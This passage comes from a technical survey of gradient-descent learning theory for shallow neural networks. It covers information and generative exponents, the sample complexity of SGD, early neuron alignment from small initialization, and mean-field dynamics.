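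Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) derived this formula in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, with an extra factor of 2 because they scaled the loss differently. The most important quantity in it is what they called the information exponent k, the lowest degree j ≥ 1 with c_j ≠ 0. When m is 0.01, m² is 0.0001 and m³ is 0.000001, so a neuron with a high information exponent starts on an extremely flat part of the loss.

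ReLU and the sigmoid have k = 1, while z² and |z| have k = 2 because even functions contain only even degrees. Small changes to the activation can change k. The cubic z³ equals √6 h₃ + 3h₁, so it has k = 1, but subtracting 3z removes the h₁ term and raises k to 3.

### The equation for the overlap

Gradient flow on the correlation loss moves w to increase Σ_j c_j² m^j. Because w keeps length one, only the part of the gradient at right angles to w counts. That part is Σ_j j c_j² m^(j−1) times the vector v − mw, whose inner product with v is 1 − m². Hence

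dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σ_j j c_j² m^(j−1).

The squared loss gives the same equation, because for Gaussian inputs the self-term points along w and cannot rotate it.

Near m = 0 the lowest degree dominates, and dm/dt ≈ k c_k² m^(k−1). The solution depends on k:

- For k = 1, m grows at the constant rate c₁², so the time to reach a sizeable overlap does not depend on d.
- For k = 2, m grows exponentially, like e^(2c₂²t). Growing from 1/√d to a constant takes a time of about ln d/(4c₂²).
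- For k ≥ 3, the growth rate itself depends on m, and 1/m^(k−2) falls at the constant rate k(k−2)c_k². The time is about d^((k−2)/2)/(k(k−2)c_k²).

For a pure target σ = h_k with coefficient 1 and d = 10,000, integrating the full equation gives the following times.

| k | From m = 0.01 to 0.5 | From m = 0.5 to 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 1.0 |

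Ben Arous and colleagues call the two stages the search phase and the descent phase. With a million inputs (d = 10⁶), the search phase takes 3.2 units of time for k = 2 and 125,000 for k = 4. The descent phase takes as long as before because its length doesn't depend on d.

The first small turn takes most of the search time. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, the overlap takes three quarters of the 1,250 time units to go from 0.01 to 0.02, a turn of about half a degree. At time 1,238 it is still only 0.1, and the loss has fallen by 0.01%. For k ≥ 3 the loss has no curvature in the direction of the teacher at m = 0, so the overlap does not grow exponentially as it would near an ordinary saddle.

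Half of all random starts have a negative overlap, m < 0, and their outcome depends on the activation. For k = 1, the overlap rises through zero. If the activation is even, −v is as good a solution as v, and the student converges to −v. For h₃, dm/dt is proportional to m², so an overlap that starts below zero slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore state their results for starts with m ≥ 0.

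If the student and teacher have different activations, with coefficients b_j and c_j, the product b_j c_j replaces c_j² and can be negative. If the lowest-degree non-zero product has degree 2 and is negative, the loss has a local minimum at m = 0, and a student that starts close to it never aligns with the teacher. Ben Arous and colleagues also describe a mismatch in which the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. The student then leaves m = 0 but stops at m = 1/√2, 45° from the teacher.

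### From training time to examples

One-pass SGD with step size η needs n = t/η examples to cover gradient-flow time t, so the number of examples depends on how large η can be.

Noise limits the step size η. Each step changes the overlap m by a random amount of order η, and over n steps these changes accumulate to about η√n. If that is much larger than the starting overlap of 1/√d, the noise hides the signal. For k ≥ 3, the search therefore needs ηn of order d^((k−2)/2) while η√n stays below about d^(−1/2). Dividing the first by the second gives √n of order d^((k−1)/2), so the search takes n of order d^(k−1) steps, with η of order d^(−k/2).

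For k = 4 and d = 10,000, training requires on the order of d³ examples, or a trillion. Steps of size 1/d would cover the flow time of 1,250 with only 12.5 million examples, but steps that large are far too noisy.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this estimate is right for one-pass SGD with w kept at length one. Up to logarithmic factors, the neuron needs order d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. With substantially fewer examples, its overlap stays near zero. The descent phase uses only order d examples for every k, so for k ≥ 2 nearly all the data is used in the search. In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, they gave a z² neuron 300,000 examples and a z³ − 3z neuron 90 million. The length of the search phase varied widely between runs. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged quickly for both kinds of neuron and closely followed gradient flow.

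Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, show that the lower bound holds even when w is not kept at length one and the steps are not tiny. They study ordinary SGD on the correlation loss for a two-layer network, with steps up to roughly 1/√d. While the gradient signal is weak, the weights behave almost like a random walk with no preferred direction, so their overlap with the teacher stays near 1/√d. The network still needs about d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 2.

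*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) derives the behavior near m = 0 for steps of order 1/d. Once the neuron's length has settled, the rescaled overlap √d·m follows a random process. If k ≥ 3, this process keeps drifting back to zero, whereas gradient flow would slowly carry the overlap away from it. If k = 2, the drift can be toward or away from zero, and for z² the direction depends on the step size and the label noise. Gradient flow is therefore a poor guide to the search phase unless the steps are much smaller than 1/d.

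### Smoothing the loss and transforming the labels

The d^(k−1) requirement is specific to one-pass SGD, and other methods need fewer examples. Smoothing the loss by averaging gradients over many perturbed copies of the weights raises the signal relative to the noise. According to Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, this lowers the requirement to d^(k/2) for k ≥ 2. Adding random noise to gradient descent can have a similar effect. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) does this, averages the weights over time, then continues with one-pass SGD from the average, and also reaches d^(k/2).

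That is the limit for correlational methods, which use the labels only through averages of the form E[y·g(x)], where g is a function of the input. The gradient of the squared loss has this form. Other methods can first apply a function to the labels, which may lower the information exponent.

For example, the labels of the target h₃ have no component of degree 1 or 2. Squaring them produces a degree-2 component with coefficient 3√2, about 4.2, and cubing them produces a degree-1 component with a coefficient of about 22. Training a neuron on y³ instead of y is therefore a problem with k = 1.

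Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent, written g here, as the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. For polynomials, g is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. The information exponent can be much larger than g. If the label is z times independent mean-zero noise, the average label is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite, but squaring the labels lowers it to 2.

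SGD can also transform the labels implicitly when it takes two steps on the same example. The first step, of size η, adds ηyσ'(w·x)x to w. Since ‖x‖² is about d, this shifts w·x by about ηdyσ'(w·x). The gradient at the second step contains y times σ' evaluated at the shifted point, and expanding this in powers of the shift gives terms in y², y³ and so on. The requirement then drops to d^(g−1), or about d when g is 1 or 2.

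This works only if the shift is large enough, which requires a first step of order 1/d. Tsiolis and colleagues show that as the first step shrinks, the number of examples needed rises back to d^(k−1). They find the same change in a method that updates the output weight first and then w on the same example. For h₃, the neuron can find its direction with about d examples if the output-weight learning rate is of order 1, but needs about d² if the rate is d^(−1/2) or less. Their simulation of one neuron with 50 inputs showed both regimes.

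Full-batch gradient flow reuses its examples throughout training but never takes a large step. Tsiolis and colleagues note that its best known guarantees on the squared loss still depend on the information exponent. Reuse alone is evidently not enough to explain the improvement.

### What reuse does for even targets

No transformation of the labels can bring an even target below k = 2, because any function of an even function is also even. Reusing the data can still remove a logarithmic factor from the number of examples needed. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on such targets. With the activation z² and the correlation loss, full-batch gradient flow fails if n is much smaller than d log d, so it does no better than one-pass SGD. If the activation of both networks levels off for large z, full-batch gradient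 flow needs only order d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d.

The cause is a few examples with very large labels. For the activation z², gradient flow converges to the top eigenvector of the matrix (2/n)Σ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ, and with too little data those examples, rather than the teacher, determine that eigenvector. An activation that levels off limits their influence. Kovačević and colleagues also prove that with the squared loss and very small starting weights, gradient descent recovers the teacher exactly from order d examples, after a search of order log d steps.

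Once the number of examples needed is of order d, the constant in front matters. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) train one neuron with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on labels equal to z². From a random start, the neuron needs about 6d examples, while the best known efficient methods need about d/2. Starting the neuron from a direction computed by such a method cuts the 6d by a factor of about five. Their predicted threshold matches simulations with up to 4,000 inputs, but one step in the argument, going from the early shape of the loss to the later course of training, is still heuristic.

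### The sample bounds in 2026

Some targets remain hard after any transformation of the label. For example, both exponents are 4 for z²e^(−z²). Almost every label comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, their probabilities make the average of z² exactly 1, the same as without the label. No function of the label therefore gives information about the teacher at degree 2, and the same is true at degrees 1 and 3 because the target is even in z.

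Such a balance is unusual. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that g is at most 2 for almost all common targets, but Damian and colleagues construct smooth targets with any chosen value of g.

They also prove that efficient algorithms need about d^(g/2) examples when g ≥ 2, and give one that succeeds with that many. The lower bound covers statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through slightly inaccurate averages, and a broad class of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2025) gives a gradient-based algorithm that trains a two-layer network with this many examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every g. The algorithm perturbs the weights during training, so the result does not extend to plain SGD.

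The table compares the requirements for the two hard examples, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Method | General requirement | h₃ (k = 3, g = 1) | z²e^(−z²) (k = 4, g = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pass SGD | d^(k−1), at least d | d² | d³ |
| Best correlational method | d^(k/2), at least d | d^1.5 | d² |
| SGD using each example twice, with a large first step | d^(g−1), at least d | d | d³ |
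| Best efficient method | d^(g/2), at least d | d | d² |
| Exhaustive search | d | d | d |

The lower bounds for efficient methods are strong evidence, but they do not cover every algorithm. Damian and colleagues note that for noiseless labels |z|, methods based on lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, need fewer examples than the usual efficient methods. By contrast, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that for even targets, the gap between exhaustive search and efficient methods can become large as label noise grows.

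### Several directions

When the teacher depends on several directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. If z_i = v_i·x for perpendicular unit vectors v_i, the teacher's Hermite expansion is a sum of products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₃). Training finds the directions in stages. The size of the jump to the next stage is the lowest degree in the missing directions among the terms that involve at least one of them. The leap exponent is the largest of these jumps.

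A small example is the target z₁ + z₁z₂. A single neuron cannot reproduce it, but its overlaps m₁ and m₂ with the two directions show how the stages work. If the neuron's activation has positive coefficients c₁ and c₂, its correlation with the labels is c₁m₁ + √2 c₂m₁m₂. Near zero overlap, this gives

dm₁/dt ≈ c₁ + √2 c₂m₂,  dm₂/dt ≈ √2 c₂m₁.

At first m₁ grows at a constant rate while m₂ hardly changes. Once m₁ is sizeable, m₂ also grows at a rate that does not depend on d. Both jumps have size 1, so the leap exponent is 1 and the whole search takes constant time. Without the term z₁, each overlap can grow only in proportion to the other, so the leap exponent is 2 and the search takes time of order log d. For z₁ + z₂z₃z₄ the leap exponent is 3, because finding z₁ does not help find the other three.

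Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023) prove a general version for population gradient flow in *On Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, using the leap exponent from earlier work by Abbe and colleagues. Their student refits the best function of its current directions at every moment, instead of using a fixed activation, while the directions move slowly. The weights pass from one saddle to the next, and a jump of size s ≥ 2 takes a time of order d^(s−1). This is longer than the d^((s−2)/2) for a neuron with a fixed activation, because the refitted function is tiny at first. Its size is proportional to m^s, so the loss changes only by an amount proportional to m^(2s), as if the information exponent had doubled.

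However, refitting leaves no bad local minima, whereas a student that starts with the correct function of several directions and keeps it fixed can get stuck with high probability for some targets.

Transforming the labels also helps when there are several directions to find. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extend the generative exponent to this case and again find that efficient methods need d^(g/2) examples, or d if that is larger.

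Symmetry often makes one direction easy to find and another hard. Suppose the label is a typical function of z₁ and z₂ that stays the same when they are swapped. Montanari and Wang show that gradient descent can find the easy direction, z₁ + z₂, in a constant number of steps. No constant number of steps is enough to find the hard direction, z₁ − z₂. The sum of two perpendicular ReLU teachers is a target of this kind, with a leap exponent of 2.

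## Why do neurons learn almost independently when training starts from small weights?

Each student neuron trains on the teacher's labels minus the output of the other student neurons. If all the weights start small, that output is close to zero, so at first each neuron trains almost as if it were alone. This independence ends when the student's output becomes comparable to the teacher's. What a neuron has learned by then depends on the scale of the starting weights, the inputs and the activation.

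### The correlation loss

For ReLU neurons with every output weight fixed at 1, the teacher term in a neuron's gradient depends on the neuron's direction but not its length. The self-term and the interaction term are proportional to the lengths of the student's weight vectors, so both are small when the weights are small. If a student has 100 neurons of norm 0.001 in random directions and the teacher is a single neuron of norm 1, the interaction term is about 5% of the size of the teacher term. Most of it points along the neuron's own weight vector, so it changes the neuron's length but hardly turns it.

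Dropping the two small terms leaves gradient flow on the correlation loss

L_corr = −Σ_j a_j E[f*(x) σ(w_j·x)].

Li and colleagues obtain the correlation loss by expanding the squared loss for small ReLU weights. The expansion consists of a constant, the correlation loss, which is proportional to the weight norms, and much smaller terms that contain products of two norms. Each term in the correlation loss contains the weights of only one neuron, so training K neurons on it amounts to K separate runs of the one-neuron problem from different starting points.

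The same step works for a finite set of training examples. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) explain in *Compressive Sensing* that it amounts to replacing the network's output in the gradient with zero, which is valid only while that output is small.

### How long the independence lasts

In most practical networks, training changes the output weights too. For a ReLU neuron, write r for the norm of w, u for its direction, and g(u) = E[f*(x) σ(u·x)] for the correlation between the labels and a neuron of length one in that direction. Under the correlation loss,

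dr/dt = a g(u),  da/dt = r g(u).

Each layer's growth is proportional to the size of the other. If both start at ε and the direction has settled, both grow like εe^{λt}, where λ = g(u). One neuron contributes an output of order a·r, so K neurons pointing the same way contribute about Kε²e^{2λt}. This reaches order 1, the size of the teacher's output, at

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(1/(ε√K)).

For ε = 0.001 and K = 100, the formula gives 4.6/λ. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds 2.3/λ, and using 100 times as many neurons subtracts the same amount. With ε = 0.1 and 100 neurons, the formula gives zero because the student's output starts at order 1.

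With one ReLU teacher of length one, λ is ½, so the estimate is 9.2 units of time. A neuron that starts at 90° to the teacher grows more slowly while it turns, which increases the time to about 11. By then its norm is about 0.1 and, as in the earlier one-neuron example, its angle to the teacher has fallen to about 1°, so the neuron is nearly aligned with the teacher before the other neurons can affect it.

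When the output weights are fixed, the norm grows at the constant rate g(u) instead of exponentially, so smaller starting weights barely prolong the independence. For one teacher and K students, it ends after about 2/K units of time, or 0.02 for 100 students. But smaller neurons turn faster, as in the one-neuron problem. In 0.02 units of time, a neuron that starts at 90° from the teacher with norm 0.001 comes within about 11° of it, and one with norm 0.0001 comes within about 1°. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for two students and two teachers. The students' directions settle while their norms have hardly changed, and the norms then grow over a period that does not depend on the starting scale.

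### Directions settle before norms grow

Researchers call this first stage early alignment. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) gave the first general account of it in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A network that large could have fitted the points with a very complicated curve, but from small starting weights it usually just joined them with straight lines. Larger starting weights produced more complicated curves. During training, the kinks of the ReLU neurons moved and lined up with each other while the loss stayed almost constant, and then the loss fell.

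While the network's output is near zero, a neuron turns in the direction that increases g if its output weight is positive, and in the direction that decreases g if it is negative. On a finite set of examples, g is the average of y σ(u·x), and its gradient is the average of y·x, counting only the examples on which the neuron is active. The gradient stays the same until the neuron turns far enough to become active or inactive on an example. A neuron can stop turning only where the gradient is parallel to it, which usually happens in few directions. These directions depend only on the data, so widening the network adds none.

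Once a neuron's direction has settled, the logarithm of its norm grows at a rate equal to the magnitude of the pull on it. Maennel and colleagues conclude that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow can produce only finitely many functions from a given dataset, however many neurons the network has.

Their argument concerns infinitely small starting weights, but *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a version for weights of a definite scale. Each of K neurons starts at a scale of s/√K, so the estimate above becomes (1/λ) ln(1/s) and no longer depends on K. Let D be the length of the strongest pull the data can exert, and let κ be any number below ⅓. If s is small enough, the network's output is still at most of order s^(2−4κ) at time κ ln(1/s)/D. By then, nearly every neuron either points almost exactly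 along a settled direction or has become inactive on all the examples. The proof covers up to a third of the estimated period, for any number of neurons. It requires that g has no saddle points, near which a neuron could turn arbitrarily slowly, and that each output weight starts at least as large in absolute value as the norm of its neuron's input weights.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates the sequence with 50 neurons and a two-dimensional toy dataset. All the neurons except those that went dead gathered around two directions while their norms were small. The norms then grew, and the loss fell in two sharp drops.

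Neurons that learn independently can still learn the same thing. They all train on the same labels, so if g has a single peak, every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on some example turns toward that peak. Boursier and Flammarion construct a dataset on which training fails for this reason. It has three points, with inputs close to −1, 0 and 1 and labels close to 1, 0 and 1, and the neurons have biases. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly. But from small starting weights, all the positive neurons that are not dead align in one direction, in which they are active on all three points. Their combined output is then linear on those points, and training ends at the best-fitting straight line. If the middle label is 0.1, for example, that line is nearly flat at a height of about 0.7.

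A neuron with a positive output weight that is active on only one of the outer points could lower the loss, but none remains after alignment. A neuron with a negative output weight would only raise the loss, whatever its direction. The required starting scale does not depend on the width, so training fails even with infinitely many neurons. The result also holds under small changes to all three points.

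### A whole network that learns one neuron

Alignment in a single direction does no harm if the labels come from a single neuron. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) analyses training in such a case from start to finish. The teacher is one ReLU neuron, the student has any number of neurons, and gradient flow trains both layers on n fixed examples that span the input space. The crucial assumption is that every input lies within 45° of the teacher's weight vector.

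Any two inputs are then less than 90° apart, so turning towards one example increases a neuron's response to all the others. So a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one example becomes active on the rest one by one. A neuron with a negative output weight becomes inactive on its examples one by one until it is dead. To prove this, Chistikov and colleagues compare each neuron with an imaginary one that starts in the same place but trains with the network's output removed from its gradient. The real neuron gains or loses examples in the same order as the imaginary one, and at nearly the same times.

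By the end of this phase, the surviving neurons point in nearly the same direction. In the second phase they no longer learn independently but grow and turn together, and the hardest part of the proof shows that they stay closely aligned as they approach the teacher. Because these neurons are active on every example, the network acts almost like a single linear neuron. The loss converges to zero exponentially fast. As the starting scale tends to zero, the final network tends to one in which every non-zero neuron is a positive multiple of the teacher, so its weight matrix has rank 1. This limiting network computes the same function as the teacher on every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

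Extra student neurons contribute only a small amount to this, by making it more likely that at least one neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on some example. With standard random initialization, the probability of having such a neuron is at least 1 − (3/4)^K.

The theorem's bound on the scale of the starting weights shrinks so fast with the number of examples n that ten examples already require a scale below 10^(−1080). Chistikov and colleagues trained 200 neurons by ordinary gradient descent, with up to 1,024 input dimensions and starting scales between 16 and about 0.000000015. The final angles between active neurons shrank as the starting scale fell, even though many of the inputs were slightly more than 45° from the teacher. The effect therefore appears at scales far larger than the proof requires. The restriction on input angles matters more, because Gaussian inputs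 point in every direction and violate it badly.

Gradient flow from small starting weights does not always lead to the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights. Chistikov and colleagues show that, for some datasets, it converges to a rank-1 network even though a zero-loss rank-2 network has a smaller total norm than any zero-loss rank-1 network.

### Inputs that keep neurons apart

For some datasets, neurons learn independently even when the weights are large. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal unit vectors and each neuron is active only on its own group of examples. A neuron's gradient is a combination of the examples on which it is active, so updates cannot change its response to any other example, and it stays inactive outside its group. The errors within the group depend on that neuron alone, so the interaction term is exactly zero throughout training, even with the squared loss.

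*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* analyses this arrangement when all labels in a group have the same sign as its neuron's output weight. With very many examples, the loss falls in steps, one for each group. Each step occurs at a time inversely proportional to the root-mean-square label in its group, so the neuron whose group has the largest labels fits its examples first. If two groups have labels of similar size, their steps are hard to tell apart unless the number of examples is enormous.

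A random start will not divide the examples so neatly, but when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, it is enough for every example to start with an active neuron whose output weight has the right sign. Each neuron has a 1 in 4 chance of meeting this condition for a given example, so the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^K. With 1,000 examples and 47 neurons, this chance is below 1%. The paper's guarantee holds for any starting scale, provided that each output weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the norm of the same neuron's input weights and d is at least of order n².

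In experiments with 100 input dimensions, training still nearly always reached zero loss with 2,900 examples, so the requirement on d looks far too strict. But near-perpendicular inputs reduce interactions between examples more than interactions between neurons, because two neurons active on the same example still share its error. When one reduces that error, less remains for the other to learn.

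### Each neuron goes to its nearest teacher

When the teacher has several neurons, independent student neurons can end up in different places. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, train a student on the correlation loss with Gaussian inputs, keeping every weight vector at length one. The teacher is a sum of M neurons with the same activation and output weights of 1. Since the loss has no interaction term, the student neurons are exactly independent throughout training, and one neuron's path is enough to describe them all.

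Let the teachers be at right angles to each other, and let m_i be the student's overlap with teacher i. If both networks use the Hermite polynomial h_k, the overlaps follow

dm_i/dt = k (m_i^(k−1) − m_i S),  S = Σ_l m_l^k.

The sum S is the same for every teacher, so it cancels when we compare two positive overlaps:

d/dt ln(m₁/m₂) = k (m₁^(k−2) − m₂^(k−2)).

Suppose m₁ is the larger. For k = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the two overlaps become more equal and the student moves towards the average of the teachers. For k = 2, the ratio m₁/m₂ stays constant, and the student ends at a mixture determined by its starting point. For k ≥ 3, the ratio grows. With k = 3 and starting overlaps of 0.012 and 0.010, m₂ is only about 0.05 when m₁ reaches 0.3.

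Şimşek and colleagues prove that the student converges to the teacher it is most closely aligned with at the start. The proof covers activations with several Hermite components, provided there is no first-degree signal, there is some signal of degree 3 or more, and the student's and teacher's coefficients have matching signs. For even activations, the result holds from almost every random start if alignment is measured by the size of the overlap, ignoring its sign. For other activations, the proof assumes that all M overlaps start positive, which happens in only about one random start in a thousand with ten perpendicular teachers. For k ≥ 3, the search takes the same order of time as with a single teacher.

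Whether the students find every teacher is then a matter of luck at the start. By symmetry, each student is equally likely to be closest to any of the M teachers. This is the coupon-collector problem, in which someone buys packets containing one of M coupons at random until they have the full set. The last few coupons take the longest, because most packets by then contain duplicates. On average the collector needs

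M (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ M ln M + 0.58M

packets. For ten teachers, that means about 29 students. With exactly ten students, the chance that each teacher gets one is about 1 in 2,800.

Şimşek and colleagues show that the chance of K students missing at least one of M teachers is at most M e^(−K/M), which becomes small once K is somewhat larger than M ln M. A fixed number of students per teacher is not enough as M grows. With 100 teachers and 400 students, an average of 1.8 teachers have no student.

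Fewer students end up duplicating each other under the squared loss than under the correlation loss. Şimşek and colleagues simulated two teachers and ten students, starting with one teacher that was not the closest to any student. No student learned that teacher under the correlation loss, but at least one did under the squared loss, because students that had gathered at the same teacher repelled each other. The students that learned each teacher still went to the nearest one, much as they did under the correlation loss.

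*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) describes a related effect, in which students with small weights move almost independently and a student's norm becomes large only after the student has aligned with a teacher direction. The student's output then cancels that teacher's contribution to the labels, so the teacher no longer attracts the remaining students, which can converge to other teachers.

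### When the teachers are too similar

The nearest-teacher rule breaks down if the teachers point in similar directions. For two teachers at an angle α, a student at an angle φ from their bisector has a correlation with the labels of

cos^k(α/2 − φ) + cos^k(α/2 + φ).

The second derivative at φ = 0 shows that the bisector is a local maximum of this correlation when (k − 1) tan²(α/2) < 1. For k = 3, this condition holds when the teachers are less than 70.5° apart. In that case, a student that starts close enough to the bisector converges to it and matches neither teacher.

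Şimşek and colleagues extend the calculation to M teachers in which every pair has the same overlap β. The average direction changes from a saddle to a local minimum of the correlation loss at

β = (k − 2)/(M + k − 2).

| Teachers | Threshold for h₃ | Threshold for h₄ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 (71°) | 0.50 (60°) |
| 10 | 0.09 (85°) | 0.17 (80°) |
| 100 | 0.010 (89.4°) | 0.020 (88.9°) |

With many teachers, even a slight similarity between them is enough, because their pulls towards the average add up. If the activation has several Hermite components, the average is guaranteed to be a saddle when the similarity is below the threshold for the lowest degree, and a minimum when it is above the threshold for the highest.

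The threshold applies only near the average, so a student that starts elsewhere might still reach a single teacher. In simulations with two teachers, students stopped reaching a single teacher and converged to the average instead at a β only slightly different from the threshold. For ReLU teachers, the first-degree component also pulls students towards the average, and even two perpendicular teachers are too similar for the correlation loss to separate.

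## Can a neuron in a very wide network be studied against a fixed background?

The correlation loss is accurate only while the student's output is small. In a very wide network, we can keep the interaction term throughout training and still study one neuron at a time, because each neuron barely changes the background it trains against. But the neurons create that background together, so it changes as they learn.

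### One neuron among many

Write the student as an average instead of a sum:

f(x) = (1/K) Σ_j σ(w_j·x).

Removing one neuron changes the output by an amount of order 1/K. The gradient with respect to w_j also has a factor of 1/K, which would make neurons move more slowly in wider networks. Theorists cancel this factor by speeding up time by K, and the training equation becomes

dw_j/dt = E[(f*(x) − f(x)) σ'(w_j·x) x].

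All neurons respond to a common field, the residual f* − f. In the mean-field scaling described in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), each neuron supplies only 1/K of the output but still moves by an amount of order one. Simon and colleagues contrast this scaling with the one that produces the lazy regime, in which the weights hardly move.

The self-term limits a neuron's length in a small network, but in a wide one it is one of K similar terms in an average, so it vanishes as K grows. A neuron then stops growing only when the network as a whole has fitted the labels.

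### An equation for the distribution of neurons

When K is very large, a density ρ(w) can replace the list of weight vectors. The output is then f_ρ(x) = ∫ σ(w·x) ρ(w) dw, and each neuron moves downhill on the potential

Ψ(w; ρ) = E[(f_ρ(x) − f*(x)) σ(w·x)].

The potential is low where a neuron's output correlates with the residual. Neurons move but never appear or disappear, so the density in any region changes only when neurons cross its boundary. For neurons with velocity u, this gives ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu). Gradient descent has u = −∇Ψ, so the two minus signs cancel:

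∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(w; ρ)).

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that one-pass SGD follows this equation, up to a choice of time units, over a fixed training time. The proof requires the width to be much larger than the number of weights per neuron, and the step size to be much smaller than the inverse of that number. They tested the equation on a network with 800 neurons and 40 inputs, trained to separate two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different spreads. Rotating the inputs doesn't change this problem, so a rotationally symmetric ρ stays symmetric and only the lengths of the weight vectors matter. The predicted distribution of lengths closely matched the histograms from SGD.

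The loss is a convex function of ρ, because mixing two distributions of neurons mixes their outputs. This does not guarantee that training finds the minimum. Gradient flow has to move each neuron along a continuous path, and Mei and colleagues point out that it cannot transfer neurons directly between separate regions. According to *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026), Chizat and Bach (2018) proved convergence to a global minimum in the infinite-width limit under certain conditions. That theorem does not give how wide a finite network must be to behave the same way.

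### Independent only given the field

In the infinite-width limit, the field is an average over infinitely many neurons, so it is no longer random. A neuron's path depends only on its own starting point and the history of the field. Neurons that start independently therefore stay independent. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

This is a weaker kind of independence than under the correlation loss, where the field is always f*. Here, the field weakens as the other neurons learn. The effect is easy to see with one teacher v, weight vectors of length one, and the Hermite activation h_k in both networks. In high dimension, a neuron is then described by its overlap m_j with the teacher. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, write the mean-field equation in terms of this overlap and the output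 weight. With output weights fixed at 1, it reduces to

dm_j/dt = (1 − q) k m_j^(k−1) (1 − m_j²),

where q is the average of m_l^k over all neurons. Apart from the factor 1 − q, this is the equation for a neuron training alone. The other neurons change how fast neuron j travels along its path, but not the path itself.

For k = 1, the equation has an exact solution. If every neuron starts perpendicular to the teacher, the overlaps stay equal, and the time to reach overlap q is

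t = ¼ · (1 + q)/(1 − q) + ¼ ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)) − ¼.

| Overlap reached | Time for one neuron alone | Time in a very wide network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 3.8 | 501 |

The neurons in the wide network approach v from all sides, so the parts of their weights perpendicular to v cancel in the average. The network's output is then q(v·x), and the residual shrinks to (1 − q)(v·x). When the overlap q reaches 0.99, the field has 1% of its original strength. A neuron studied against the original field would reach the same overlap in about a twentieth of the time.

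### Why the standard error bounds grow exponentially

A finite network has a slightly different field, because its neurons are only a random sample from ρ. The resulting error is initially of order 1/√K, but it can grow during training. To track it, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, pair each neuron in the finite network with a copy that starts in the same place but moves in the infinite network's field. Let Δ_j be the displacement between the two. To first order,

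dΔ_j/dt = D_j Δ_j − (1/K) Σ_l H_jl Δ_l + ε_j.

The matrix D_j is the local part, which describes how neuron j's velocity changes when that neuron is displaced and the field stays the same. The matrices H_jl are the interaction part, which describes how displacing neuron l changes the force on neuron j. The last term, ε_j, contains the sampling error of order 1/√K, a similar error if the training data are finite, and second-order terms in the displacements.

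The standard argument uses Grönwall's inequality, which replaces D and H with their largest possible values. If displacements grow at a rate of at most C, the bound on the error grows like e^{Ct}/√K. This is acceptable for short training times, but if training takes a time of order log d, the factor e^{Ct} is a power of d, and so is the width needed to keep the bound small.

The bound becomes useless for longer training. In the earlier example with k = 4 and 10,000 inputs, a neuron took 1,250 units of time to find the teacher. Even with C = 1, offsetting a factor of e^1250 would take more than 10^1085 neurons.

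### Following a network through a long search

The true growth is much slower, because a neuron near m = 0 is on a very flat part of the potential. A small displacement in m grows in proportion to the neuron's velocity, which is proportional to m^(k−1) when m is small. In the k = 4 example, the displacement therefore grows by a factor of about 94,000 as the overlap rises from 0.01 to 0.5. For general k, the factor is of order d^((k−1)/2), a power of d instead of an exponential.

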